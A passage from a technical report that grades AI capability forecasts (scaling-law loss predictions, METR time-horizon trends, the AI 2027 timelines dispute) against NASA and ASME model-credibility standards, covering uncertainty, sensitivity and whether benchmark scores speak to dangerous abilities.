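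The result for Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

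The November results fall between the two forecasts. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading AI models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of roughly 40 hours, Cotra's first median was 40 percent too low, and the result is at the 80th percentile. The simple trend was too low by at least half. The revised guess looks much too high so far, though the year has a few weeks left. METR also used a new set of tasks in November, so some of the growth since February may come from that change.

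Anyone who scheduled tests using the simple trend would have run them late. If the horizon grew steadily from 12 hours in February to 40 in November, it passed 20 hours around June, about six months earlier than the trend predicted.

Cotra's forecast also shows that overlapping intervals can be weak evidence of agreement. The February measurement, 5.3 to 66 hours, contained the whole range of 15 to 40 hours that Cotra had given for December, so the forecast passed NASA's minimum test for agreement ten months before the date it was made for. Cotra was right to give more weight to the long tasks the AI model had solved than to this overlap.

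### Grades for the inputs and the comparisons

All three forecasts stay at level 0 for validation under NASA's standard because benchmark forecasts fail conceptual validation. Pimpale and colleagues say there is no inherent reason for a release date to affect performance. They use it as a proxy for more compute and better methods, which is sensible but does not explain why compute and methods should keep improving at their past rates.

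The future date in these forecasts is exact and needs no source, but the forecasts also need an input that is much harder to trace, which weakens their input pedigree. Pimpale and colleagues had to assume a level of elicitation, which they defined only by the kind of scaffold. Cotra had to choose a rate of progress partly by judgement. The pedigree of a compute input depends on who is forecasting, because a developer knows its own planned budget while outsiders can only guess it.

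The last two columns use the ASME standard's approach. The rigour levels come from ASME's early slides, where level (b) means calculating the differences and level (c) also includes the uncertainty on one side.

| Forecast | Data pedigree | Input pedigree | Rigour of comparison | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 1: the scores are public, but many come from different scaffolds, and AI models had seen some answers | 1: exact date, loosely defined elicitation | (b) | 4 to 6 points too high |
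| Zhang and colleagues, upper boundaries | 2 or 3: consistent tests and released data, but estimated compute | 2 or 3 for a developer's own budget; 0 for a competitor's undisclosed one | (b) | Within 2 points of the intended coverage on four of six benchmarks |
| Cotra, time horizon | 1: METR publishes its data, but researchers estimated the lengths of most long tasks | 1: exact date, rate of progress partly a judgement | (c) | Median about 40 percent too low |

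The forecasts by Cotra and by Pimpale and colleagues reach only level (a) for the number of test samples, because there was only one result to check each against. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of AI models to check against, enough for level (c), but only within the range of budgets they had already seen.

Better records would raise the pedigree grades more than a better curve would. An evaluator could keep a private set of tasks, run every new AI model on them in both a fixed simple scaffold and the best one available, and publish the two scores separately. Forecasters could then tell how much of a trend came from the AI models and how much from the way people tested them. The records would still lack compute figures, because only the developers can disclose them.

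## Uncertainty and sensitivity of the forecasts

Marin forecast a single number for the loss of each large run, while Cotra gave a range for the time horizon. A decision maker needs to know the range and what the forecaster left out of it. NASA's standard grades both under "uncertainty characterization" and has a separate factor, "results robustness", for how well the forecaster knows what would change the answer.

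### Six sources of uncertainty

For level 2 on uncertainty characterization, NASA requires a team to classify its sources of uncertainty as aleatory (natural variation) or epistemic (lack of knowledge). The main sources in a capability forecast could be classified as follows.

| Source | Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Two runs of one recipe start from different random numbers and end with slightly different losses | Aleatory | The developer can measure the spread, but cannot know where in it the large run will land |
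| Fitted parameters | The exponent might be 0.34 or 0.36 | Epistemic | More small runs would narrow it down |
| Model form | The curve might bend beyond the data | Epistemic | Larger runs or a better theory would settle it |
| Future inputs | A competitor's training compute next year | Epistemic | The competitor may already know its budget |
| Measurement error | An AI model passes a task once and fails it the next time; some tasks are faulty | Both | Luck in single attempts is aleatory, while faulty tasks are something an audit can find |
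| Elicitation | A better scaffold might raise the score by 20 points | Epistemic | More work on the scaffold would show how much |

Over 20 training runs, noise makes some results better than forecast and others worse, so its effects roughly average out. A wrong equation, however, can make all 20 forecasts miss in the same direction.

NASA also counts numerical errors, such as the early stop in DeepMind's fitting program, as a source of uncertainty.

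### What a standard prediction interval covers

Suppose a developer subtracts the floor from each loss and plots the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of compute. Under a power law the points lie on a straight line. Statisticians have a standard formula for the range in which one new point should fall:

y ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

- y is the value that the line predicts for the new run.
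- s is the typical scatter of the small runs around the line.
- t depends on the confidence level and the number of runs. For 95 percent confidence and eight runs, it is 2.45.
- n is the number of small runs.
- x₀ is the logarithm of the new run's compute, and x̄ is the average logarithm for the small runs.
- Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the small runs from x̄. It grows as the runs spread over a wider range.

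For eight runs spaced evenly on a log scale from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹·⁵ operations, and a target of 10²⁴, x̄ is 19.75 and Sxx is 10.5. The first three rows below are the terms under the square root.

| | At the centre of the data | At 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new run | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty in the height of the line (1/n) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Uncertainty in the slope | 0 | 1.72 |
| Square root of the total | 1.06 | 1.69 |
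| Interval if the scatter is 1 percent | ±2.6 percent | ±4.1 percent |

The percentages refer to the loss above the floor. The target uses more than 300 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, yet its interval is only 1.6 times as wide as the interval at the centre of the data.

The interval is this narrow because the formula allows for errors in the line's height and slope but assumes that the line stays straight. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws a similar band around a forecast from invented runs, and notes that the band holds only if the floor and the power law are right. If the developer also has to estimate the floor, the uncertainty grows.

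With ten small runs at each of the eight budgets, the interval at the target would shrink from 4.1 to 2.2 percent. Adding more could never bring it below about 2 percent, because the large run has noise of its own.

A developer can partly allow for a bend by adding a squared term to the line. With the same eight runs and the same scatter, this widens the interval at the target from 4.1 to about 14 percent. A bend is hard to detect in the small runs, because a curve can stay within 1.4 percent of the straight line at all eight of them and still be 14 percent away from it at the target. Subtracting a floor that is slightly too low is enough to produce a bend. Even the wider interval assumes that the line bends steadily, without a sudden break.

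### Two curves through the same scores

Uncertainty about the equation matters more for benchmark scores, because nobody has a good theory of what the curve should look like. In an invented example, two analysts fit S-shaped curves to the scores of four small AI models. One assumes that scores can rise to 100 percent, while the other assumes a ceiling of 50 percent, perhaps because half the tasks are faulty or need a skill that models can't learn from the training text.

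| Compute relative to the smallest run | Score with a ceiling of 100 percent | Score with a ceiling of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 27 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 6,561 | 72 | 42 |

On a 500-task test, chance alone typically moves a score of 7 percent by about one percentage point, so the four small models' scores are too imprecise to determine which curve is right. The curves are 30 points apart at 243 times the compute of the largest small model.

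If the danger level is 60 percent, one curve puts the large AI model well above it, and the other implies that no AI model will ever reach it. Averaging the two forecasts gives 57 percent, which looks safe but matches neither analyst's forecast, so the analysts should report both results. At level 2, NASA accepts a simple range like this as a way of carrying uncertainty through to the result.

The choice of equation also affects forecasts made from real data. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an equation that lets several inputs, such as parameters and data, vary at once, and reports that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than other equations on the same set of results.

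### Doubling times of seven and four months

A modest change in the doubling time of an exponential trend can greatly change the forecast. Time horizons that double every seven months grow about 11-fold in two years (2^(24/7) ≈ 11), while those that double every four months grow 64-fold. Starting from a horizon of one working week, the first trend reaches about 11 weeks and the second reaches well over a year.

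The gap is smaller for forecasts of when AI models will reach a given horizon. Going from one working week to four takes two doublings, which is 14 months on the slower trend and 8 on the faster one. A developer scheduling tests would be wise to plan for 8 months.

The measurements leave the doubling time uncertain. METR estimated 165 days with its old collection of tasks and 131 days with the larger one, which imply growth of about 21-fold and 48-fold, respectively, over two years.

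### How often the intervals were right

If a forecaster's 80 percent intervals are well calibrated, about 80 percent of outcomes fall inside them. Hu and colleagues tested this for benchmark scores. They trained a small neural network on the records of many training runs to predict the remaining scores of a new run from its first fifth. The network also estimates the 10th and 90th percentiles for each predicted score, which bound an 80 percent interval.

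The range between those two values contained 77.6 percent of the real scores. The range from a simpler version, which used only earlier scores and no losses, contained 74.6 percent. Both ranges were slightly too narrow, but this is a good result for single tasks. Some of the tests used larger AI models than those used to train the network, with up to 12 billion parameters compared with a maximum of 1 billion in training.

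The network cannot produce these intervals before a training run starts, because it needs scores from the first fifth of the run. The intervals may also be unreliable for a dangerous task, because 77.6 percent is an average across tasks. The average would be the same if the intervals contained 95 percent of outcomes on four fifths of the tasks and only 8 percent on the rest.

Bryant and Liu calculated intervals for loss with conformal prediction, which uses a method's past errors to decide how wide its next interval should be. They did this in three steps:

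1. Set aside some runs that lie in the direction of the extrapolation, such as those with more compute, and forecast their losses.
2. Record each error and sort the errors by size.
3. Widen the next forecast until the interval would have covered 90 percent of those errors.

They then compared the intervals with held-out runs that used more compute or more data, so these tests also went beyond the scale of the runs used for the fit. The method works without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but it assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, which becomes doubtful if the next run is 300 times larger. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage also takes at least nine past errors, or 19 if the upper and lower limits are set separately, and Marin has only a few results from large runs that it forecast in advance.

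*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) examines trends across released AI models and reports 95 percent intervals that contained nearly all the observed scores. To predict one model's scores, the researchers excluded closely related models of the same size from the fit. Models of similar size from other developers could remain, so the result is weaker evidence that the intervals would hold for models larger than any yet released.

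Most of these intervals were narrow, and their width came mainly from the scatter of scores around the curve, not from uncertainty in the fit. The scatter looks aleatory, but some of it may come from differences in training recipes that the analysts cannot see, and that part might shrink if developers disclosed their recipes.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that starts from a range of plausible curves and gives more weight to those that match the data. The resulting uncertainty intervals can be trusted only if the real curve resembles one in the starting range, so their reliability still depends on the choice of equation.

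### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 and a model of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. In June the blogger titotal published a critique of the model, and the forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

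Much of the dispute was about the shape of the growth curve. The forecasters had given 45 percent weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The table compares this with exponential growth, assuming the first doubling takes five months in both cases.

| Months from the start | Growth if every doubling takes five months | Growth if each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
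|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 | 28-fold | 74-fold |
| 36 | 147-fold | 4,300-fold |
| 48 | 776-fold | 1.6 billion-fold |

The curves are hard to tell apart after a year. In the last column, the doubling times add up to 50 months (5/(1 − 0.9)), so the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. Titotal objected that this happens on the same date even if today's horizon is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

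The forecasters replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI systems are. If today's horizon were that short, the current doubling time would have to be longer, which would shift the whole curve later. This is reasonable, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time depend on each other, so changing only one of them is a misleading test of sensitivity.

The forecasters conceded that their thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. They now think they should have given it more weight, for two reasons:

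- An AI system that was better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. To get there with a finite amount of compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.
- Long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. These carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

The first argument is fairly strong for the distant future, but it does not show when the acceleration begins. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Neither argument leads to 10 percent. The forecasters later chose a central value of 8 percent, which in the example above means the horizon becomes infinite after more than 62 months instead of 50. They also agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data.

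The critique also uncovered a programming mistake. In the model, AI assistance speeds up research, from 1.1 times the normal speed at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the program used a speedup of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 the forecasters had intended. Titotal ran the model backwards and found that it gave speedups below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI assistance had slowed research down. The forecasters had not run the model backwards before publishing.

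Fixing that programming mistake alone moved the median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic, moved the median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. In NASA's terms, the mistake was a verification failure, and a wider range of inputs would not have revealed it.

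The forecasters argue that people have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI, and that intuition combined with an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. They are probably right, but their argument supports consulting the model, not relying heavily on its median date.

### Later versions and their sensitivity

AI Futures Project's new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The group now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

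The new model is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing how much easier each doubling gets could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In its next update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement on this point can lead to "vastly different predictions". It added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates.

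The agreement between the three methods is mildly reassuring, but all three could contain the same mistake because the same people chose their inputs and the methods share much of the underlying model. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased.

The simplest version of the method based on programmers' speed has only three inputs, so its sensitivity is easy to check. It assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until programmers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speedup of 2 today and a doubling time of five months. The speedup minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this time changes with other figures that the update discusses.

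| Speedup today | Basis | Months to a 20-fold speedup, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees | 13 | 9 |

The answers range from nine months to almost four years. Today's speedup is the more influential input here, and researchers could measure it better without waiting for new AI models.

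Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, also adjusts the results by judgement. When the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. NASA calls such an adjustment a "model uncertainty factor" and recommends recording which uncertainties it is meant to cover.

METR's own model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development. METR ran the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from a range, and plotted how the date changed with each one. The date depended most on how quickly improvements to AI software get harder to find and how much more efficient the software must become to automate a larger share of the work. Only high values of both parameters would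 delay the date beyond 2036.

These results depend on the equations being right. METR could not realistically test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Grades for uncertainty and robustness

The grades below use NASA's levels and rest on the best published examples of each kind of forecast.

| Forecast | Uncertainty characterization | Results robustness | Reason |
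|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, from smaller runs of the same recipe | 1 | 2 | Marin's team described several dangers to its large run but published no interval. People who refitted the Chinchilla law measured the effect of several choices, mostly one at a time. |
| Benchmark scores, from controlled runs | 1 | 2 | Hu and colleagues give intervals, but do not separate the sources of uncertainty. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the effect of repeated runs and of different hints. |
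| Trends across released AI models | 1 | 2 | Cotra chose a range partly by judgement. METR measured how several changes to its tasks and methods affect the time horizon, but not how they combine. |
| AI Futures Model | 1, or 2 with a written classification | 2 or 3 | The forecasters put ranges on their inputs and carry them through to a date. The effect of the most disputed input is known. |
| METR's simpler model | 1 | 3 | The sensitivity study covers all eight parameters and one important combination, but the uncertainty analysis leaves out doubt about the equations. |

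None of these forecasts appears to label its sources of uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic, which NASA requires for level 2. Adding the labels is easy, but most of the forecasts also need numbers for more of these sources.

A team like Marin's could estimate the uncertainty and sensitivity of a loss forecast with little extra compute by repeating its smallest runs with different random seeds, refitting the curve without some of the runs, and trying at least two equations. A trend across other developers' AI models is harder to improve, because the analyst cannot repeat their training runs and has to guess how much they will spend.

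## Whether the evidence applies to the next AI model and to the dangerous ability

A forecaster's record may be of little use for the decision at hand, even if the forecaster gives an honest interval and every result so far has fallen inside it. The next AI model will usually be larger than any the forecaster has checked, and its developer may train it differently. The decision may also depend on something nobody has forecast, such as whether the AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

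### Which AI models count as the real system

Level 2 on validation requires tests within the real system's domain of operation, which NASA defines as the region enclosing every point at which the system has operated or is meant to operate. A bridge that will carry 40-tonne lorries will also carry 10-tonne ones, so a test with a 10-tonne lorry lies inside the bridge's domain. An AI model with 500 billion parameters, however, never operates with only 5 billion. Whether runs of smaller models lie inside its domain depends on what the team takes the real system to be.

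On a narrow reading, the real system is the coming AI model alone. Its domain of operation is the planned scale, and every smaller run lies outside it. However well the curve predicted those runs, the forecast stays at level 1 for validation until training starts. (Checkpoints would lie inside the domain, because a run passes through every smaller number of tokens on its way to the planned total.)

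The real system can be read broadly as the whole family of AI models that share a recipe, from the smallest run to the planned one. NASA's standard gives this reading some support, since a team may define the real system as one particular system or an entire class, depending on the purpose of the model. Earlier large runs then fall inside the domain, so level 2 is possible. They also count as measurements of the real system, which level 3 requires, but level 3 also requires the tests to cover a significant part of the range. If the small runs start at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, the largest tested run used 10²³ and the planned one will use 2 × 10²⁴, the tests cover 78 percent of the range on a logarithmic scale and 5 percent on an ordinary one. On either scale, the untested part includes the run that the decision is about, which is a good reason to assign no more than level 2.

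The wide reading suits planning use, where the developer wants to know how loss changes across many candidate sizes. It is too lenient for decisions about one dangerous AI model. A developer who counted small runs as the real system would also have to count them that way in NASA's influence table. The developer would then seem to have ample data on the real system before training it, and a decision with potentially catastrophic consequences would drop from red to yellow. The narrow reading is therefore safer for test-scheduling and inability use.

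### A change that the equation does not contain

A scaling law includes scale as a variable but leaves out many other features of a training run, such as whether the developer ran short of text and trained the AI model on the same text several times.

Suppose the developer has only 27 billion different tokens and wants to train an AI model with 8 billion parameters on them eight times, for a total of 216 billion tokens. With the invented constants from the first section, the standard equation gives a loss of 2.20 if D is 27 billion and 2.05 if D is 216 billion. The real loss is probably between the two. The small runs can't show where, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because each uses its text only once, so the number of different tokens always equals the total number of tokens.

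Bryant and Liu add the missing variable. In their equation, D is the number of different tokens and T is the number of tokens read, including repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of an AI model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting. Overfitting gets worse as the model grows and lessens as the supply of different text grows. A developer can find the constants only by training small AI models on repeated text.

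Bryant and Liu also measured how well the standard equation predicts runs that used more compute than the runs it was fitted to. Its typical error was about 2 percent on DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, which used each text only once, about 10 percent on a published set of runs that includes repeated text, and about 18 percent on their own runs with short stories. These sets differ in other ways too, so repetition does not explain the whole gap. An older equation designed for repeated text cut the error by more than half on the short stories, but only slightly on the published set, to about 9 percent.

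A forecaster can add only the variables that somebody has thought of. Bryant and Liu state that even their equation holds for one family of networks, one kind of text and one training recipe at a time. NASA's standard requires the instructions for using a model to include "obsolescence criteria", meaning the changes to the real system that would make the model invalid. For a scaling law, these might include repeated text, a new network design, a different mix of text and a new way of setting the learning rate. Writing them down takes almost no effort and would make it harder for a developer to keep using an old curve after the training recipe has changed.

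### How far a curve is verified

The use assessment also depends on ranges of inputs, and a forecast outside the domain of validation can still reach level 3 if it lies inside the domain of verification. Engineers simulating airflow have to work hard to show that their program solves its equations correctly under new conditions. But a scaling law is one line of arithmetic, which a calculator can evaluate as easily for 10³⁰ tokens as for 10⁹. On that view, every forecast lies inside the domain of verification and automatically meets one of the two conditions for level 3.

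NASA probably did not intend that. Under its definition, the solution must also meet the project's requirements for accuracy and precision. The fitted constants are part of the solution, and a small error in them can matter more as the forecast moves further from the data. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early, and its constants overstated the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute by about 30 percent, an error that would remain even if the equation were evaluated exactly.

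Under a stricter reading, the domain of verification would extend only as far as the team has tested its fitting program on invented data. The team would generate losses from the equation, add realistic noise, fit the curve to the small runs alone, and compare the prediction with the true value at the planned scale. This would show how far the team can rely on the program if real losses follow the equation, but not whether they do.

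The other condition is similarity to earlier uses. It seems fair to treat a new recipe as a moderate difference, which allows level 2, if the team has already used the same curve-fitting procedure successfully on several recipes. The forecast model includes that procedure as well as the curve, and the team has learned something about where the procedure goes wrong. A stricter assessor could call each forecast a first use and keep it at level 1, because every new recipe needs new constants.

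### From a loss to a harm

Even with a perfect forecast of the next AI model's loss, the developer would know little about whether the model could help with weapons. The ASME standard addresses this gap in its two applicability factors: the relevance of the quantities of interest and the relevance of the validation activities.

Medical modellers have a similar problem. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) points out that directly validating a clinical prediction may be impossible for ethical, technological or financial reasons. The ethical obstacle is at least as serious for weapons, because it would be unethical to check a forecast by having volunteers build one. The paper's framework breaks the broad question of applicability into focused questions, which a team answers with evidence and expert judgement.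 The same approach suggests four questions for a forecast about biological weapons.

| Step | Focused question | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs to the next AI model's loss | Will the curve hold at the new scale and with the new recipe? | Marin's preregistered forecasts were within 1 percent | Few large runs, each with its own recipe |
| Loss to benchmark score | Will the same loss bring the same score? | With the true loss, one conversion missed scores by 3.56 points on average | Much larger errors on unfamiliar families of AI models |
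| Benchmark score to real task | Does the test measure an ability that the real task needs? | Scores on related tests rise together | Scores on unrelated tests rise together too |
| Real task to harm | Would this help change what an attacker can do? | None from the forecast itself | Depends on the attacker's skill, materials and access, and on safeguards |

If each of the four steps in the chain has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent. If any step fails, a low forecast is no longer reassuring, although the failure does not show that the AI model is dangerous.

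### What a benchmark score measures

Psychologists have long faced the problem in the third step. They cannot measure openness or intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to many questions. Such a hidden quantity is a "construct", and a test has construct validity if its results reflect the construct that it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this idea to AI models and describes two conditions:

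- Convergent validity: scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together.
- Discriminant validity: they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities.

If scores on biology tests correlate as strongly with history scores as with one another, the biology tests may be measuring something more general, and the size of the AI model is an obvious candidate. In an invented example, scores on two biology tests have a correlation of 0.85 across many AI models, which looks like good convergent validity. But each score also has a correlation of 0.90 with model size. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90) between the tests, and controlling for size leaves a correlation of only 0.21.

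In real data, AI models that score higher on one task tend to score higher on others. Kearns reviews a study by Burnell and others of 29 AI models on 34 tasks, where the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The factor that explained the most variation in scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 AI models, the average correlation was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores. Model size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor, so the factor reflects more than size.

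Kearns argues that the two usual methods of extracting AI models' abilities from benchmark scores are incomplete. The social scientists' method leaves out the AI models' size, so the "abilities" it finds are often proxies for size. The computer scientists' method includes size but leaves out measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two in a method where size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with an error term for each score. On results from a large public leaderboard, the combined method removed a dominant factor that had apparently been a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fit more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

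This is an improvement, but those predictions were still about benchmarks, so they do not show that an ability extracted in this way predicts success at practical work. Kearns also doubts that AI models form a stable population from which to generalise, partly because developers release them selectively and partly because the population changes much faster than a human one. A link between biology scores and laboratory skill that held for last year's AI models might fail after developers start training on laboratory protocols.

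A score that mostly follows model size is easier for forecasters to predict from compute, but it provides less evidence about the particular ability that worries people.

A low score can be informative even if the test has poor construct validity. For example, an AI model that fails simple textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide someone through a difficult experiment. Once AI models pass the easy test, it no longer provides this reassurance, and the developer needs a test that is closer to the real task.

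### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

A more general objection is that validation is impossible for almost any model of the world outside a laboratory. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, had in mind models of groundwater and of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

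1. A prediction depends on a main hypothesis and on many further assumptions about inputs and surroundings.
2. A natural system is open, meaning that something missing from the model can always affect the outcome.
3. If the prediction matches the measurements, a different model might have matched them too, or two errors might have cancelled out.
4. A match therefore makes the model more probable but never proves that it represents the system.

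Concluding that a scaling law is right because its prediction came true is a logical mistake called affirming the consequent. If the law predicts a loss of 2.05 and the measured loss is 2.05, the law could still be wrong, because a curve of another shape can pass through the same point. Oreskes and colleagues call this kind of support "confirmation" and say that it comes in degrees and is always partial. They also suspected that their conclusion would hold for many economic and artificial intelligence models.

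They support their logical argument with a review of five studies that compared old groundwater forecasts with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. In studies of this kind, models that had matched past data well often failed because their basic concept was wrong or because conditions changed unexpectedly. Several had used data from too short a period.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replies that validation means that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, under stated conditions, and that validation was never supposed to establish truth. NASA's definition fits Rykiel's view because it also refers to the intended use.

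Oreskes and colleagues note that some Yucca Mountain researchers called a model valid if it was adequate for its purpose, which was to show compliance with federal regulations. That definition leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable. The same difficulty arises with alarm levels for AI. A developer might validate a forecast of when a biology score will reach 60, and the forecast might be right every time, even though the AI model becomes dangerous at 45.

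Rykiel has the stronger argument about the word, because engineers need a term for "good enough for this job". But Rykiel's definition requires the team to validate the model again if the context changes. A larger AI model with a new recipe is a changed context, so neither side would let a developer assume, without new validation, that an old success applies to it. Rykiel calls extending a model's range "qualification". Each test that the model passes in new conditions widens the range, and a failure limits the model to the conditions where it has worked. Marin's series of increasingly large training runs is a good example of qualification for predicting loss.

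The system also becomes much more open along the chain from loss to harm. In a controlled training run, the team chooses the network, the text and the test, so few surprises can come from outside. This is probably why forecasts of loss have done so much better than the groundwater models. A trend across released AI models can be altered by changes in budgets and methods at many companies. The harm that an AI model causes depends on anything an attacker might try. The argument by Oreskes and colleagues is therefore a weak objection to planning use but a very strong one to inability use, where the developer plans no test that could reveal a surprise.

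### Engineers who cannot run the full test

Some engineers have to extrapolate anyway. In the early 2000s the US nuclear weapons laboratories developed a method for judging the stockpile without testing complete weapons. Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger of Sandia National Laboratories describe it in *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*. Engineers compare the margin, which is the distance between the expected performance and the requirement, with the uncertainty in their estimate.

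One example uses simulated data for a type of battery. At least 99.5 percent of the batteries must stay above 30 volts for a set time, even in the harshest conditions. Technicians tested 500 batteries straight after production, 15 years ago, and a statistical model fits the results very well. But every battery was new when tested, so the data contain no information about the effect of age. Experts judge that ageing could lower the voltage by up to 3 volts.

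| | Margin | Uncertainty | Margin divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batteries | 3.25 volts | 0.14 volts | 23 |
| With the worst expected ageing | 0.25 volts | 0.14 volts | 1.8 |

The engineers found the problem by drawing a diagram of everything that affects the voltage and checking which causes had never varied in the tests. The problem was not visible in the fit, the sample size or the reported uncertainty.

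Forecasters could use the same method. Suppose the alarm level on a dangerous-ability test is 60 and the forecast for the next AI model is 40, give or take 4. The margin is 20 points, five times the uncertainty. But if every earlier AI model was tested with only a simple scaffold, forecasters can't tell from the data how much a better scaffold would add. On SWE-bench Verified, the best public scaffold raised one AI model's score by 29 points. A gain of that size here would put the score at 69, above the alarm level.

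*Credibility Framework* (Orient, Clay and Verstraete, 2020), a set of slides also from Sandia, describes a similar problem. Engineers can validate a simulation under only a few conditions, but they need predictions for many untested ones, where the response may jump. They combine measurements with expert judgement, partly through a table that lists each physical phenomenon, its importance, and how adequately the simulation represents it. If a phenomenon is represented less adequately than its importance requires, they have a gap to work on. A forecaster could list repeated text, later training, software tools and AI models that recognise tests in a similar table.

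AI forecasters would find it much harder to set a limit like the experts' figure of 3 volts. The experts could limit the effect of ageing because people understand batteries, and engineers could test an old battery if anyone doubted the figure. No theory limits how much a better scaffold or a new training method might add to an AI model's abilities, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Schroeder and colleagues also rely on established methods to judge physics-based models, but say they know of no formal framework for judging the credibility of statistical ones.

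Without such knowledge, a developer can still, for example, allow for at least the largest gain found so far from better tools. That would often use up the whole margin, and the developer would then have to test the AI model instead of relying on the forecast.

### Grades for use assessment

The grades below use NASA's levels. To reach even level 1, a forecast model must make assumptions that are acceptable for the proposed use and be able to produce the needed outputs.

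| Forecast and use | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger run with the same recipe, for planning | 2, or 3 with extra work | The procedure has succeeded before. Level 3 also requires a test of the fitting program at the new scale and an earlier success with a similar increase in compute. |
| Loss of a run with a new recipe, after refitting the curve, for planning | 2 | The procedure is the same, but the recipe differs moderately from earlier ones. |
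| Loss of a run that rereads its text many times, from the standard equation | 0 | The equation treats repeated tokens as new ones, which is not an acceptable assumption here. |
| Score on a dangerous-ability test, for scheduling the next test | 1 | The forecast produces the output needed, a score and a date, but forecasters have little experience with this use. |
| Absence of a dangerous ability, for inability use | 0 | The decision needs a statement about the ability, and the forecast produces only a score. |

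A forecast at level 2 or 3 that goes beyond the tested scale still needs a placard, which should list the increase in compute and any changes to the recipe.

The two gaps also limit the grade for validation, however accurate past forecasts have been. A loss forecast can reach level 2 when it is used for planning, but only level 1 when it is used before training starts to make a decision about one dangerous AI model. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are at level 0 because they fail conceptual validation. A good theory of benchmark scores would raise them only to level 1, since level 2 requires agreement with measurements of at least some important outputs. The important output here is how much an AI model helps a person with the dangerous task, and nobody appears to have compared a forecast with a measurement of this help.

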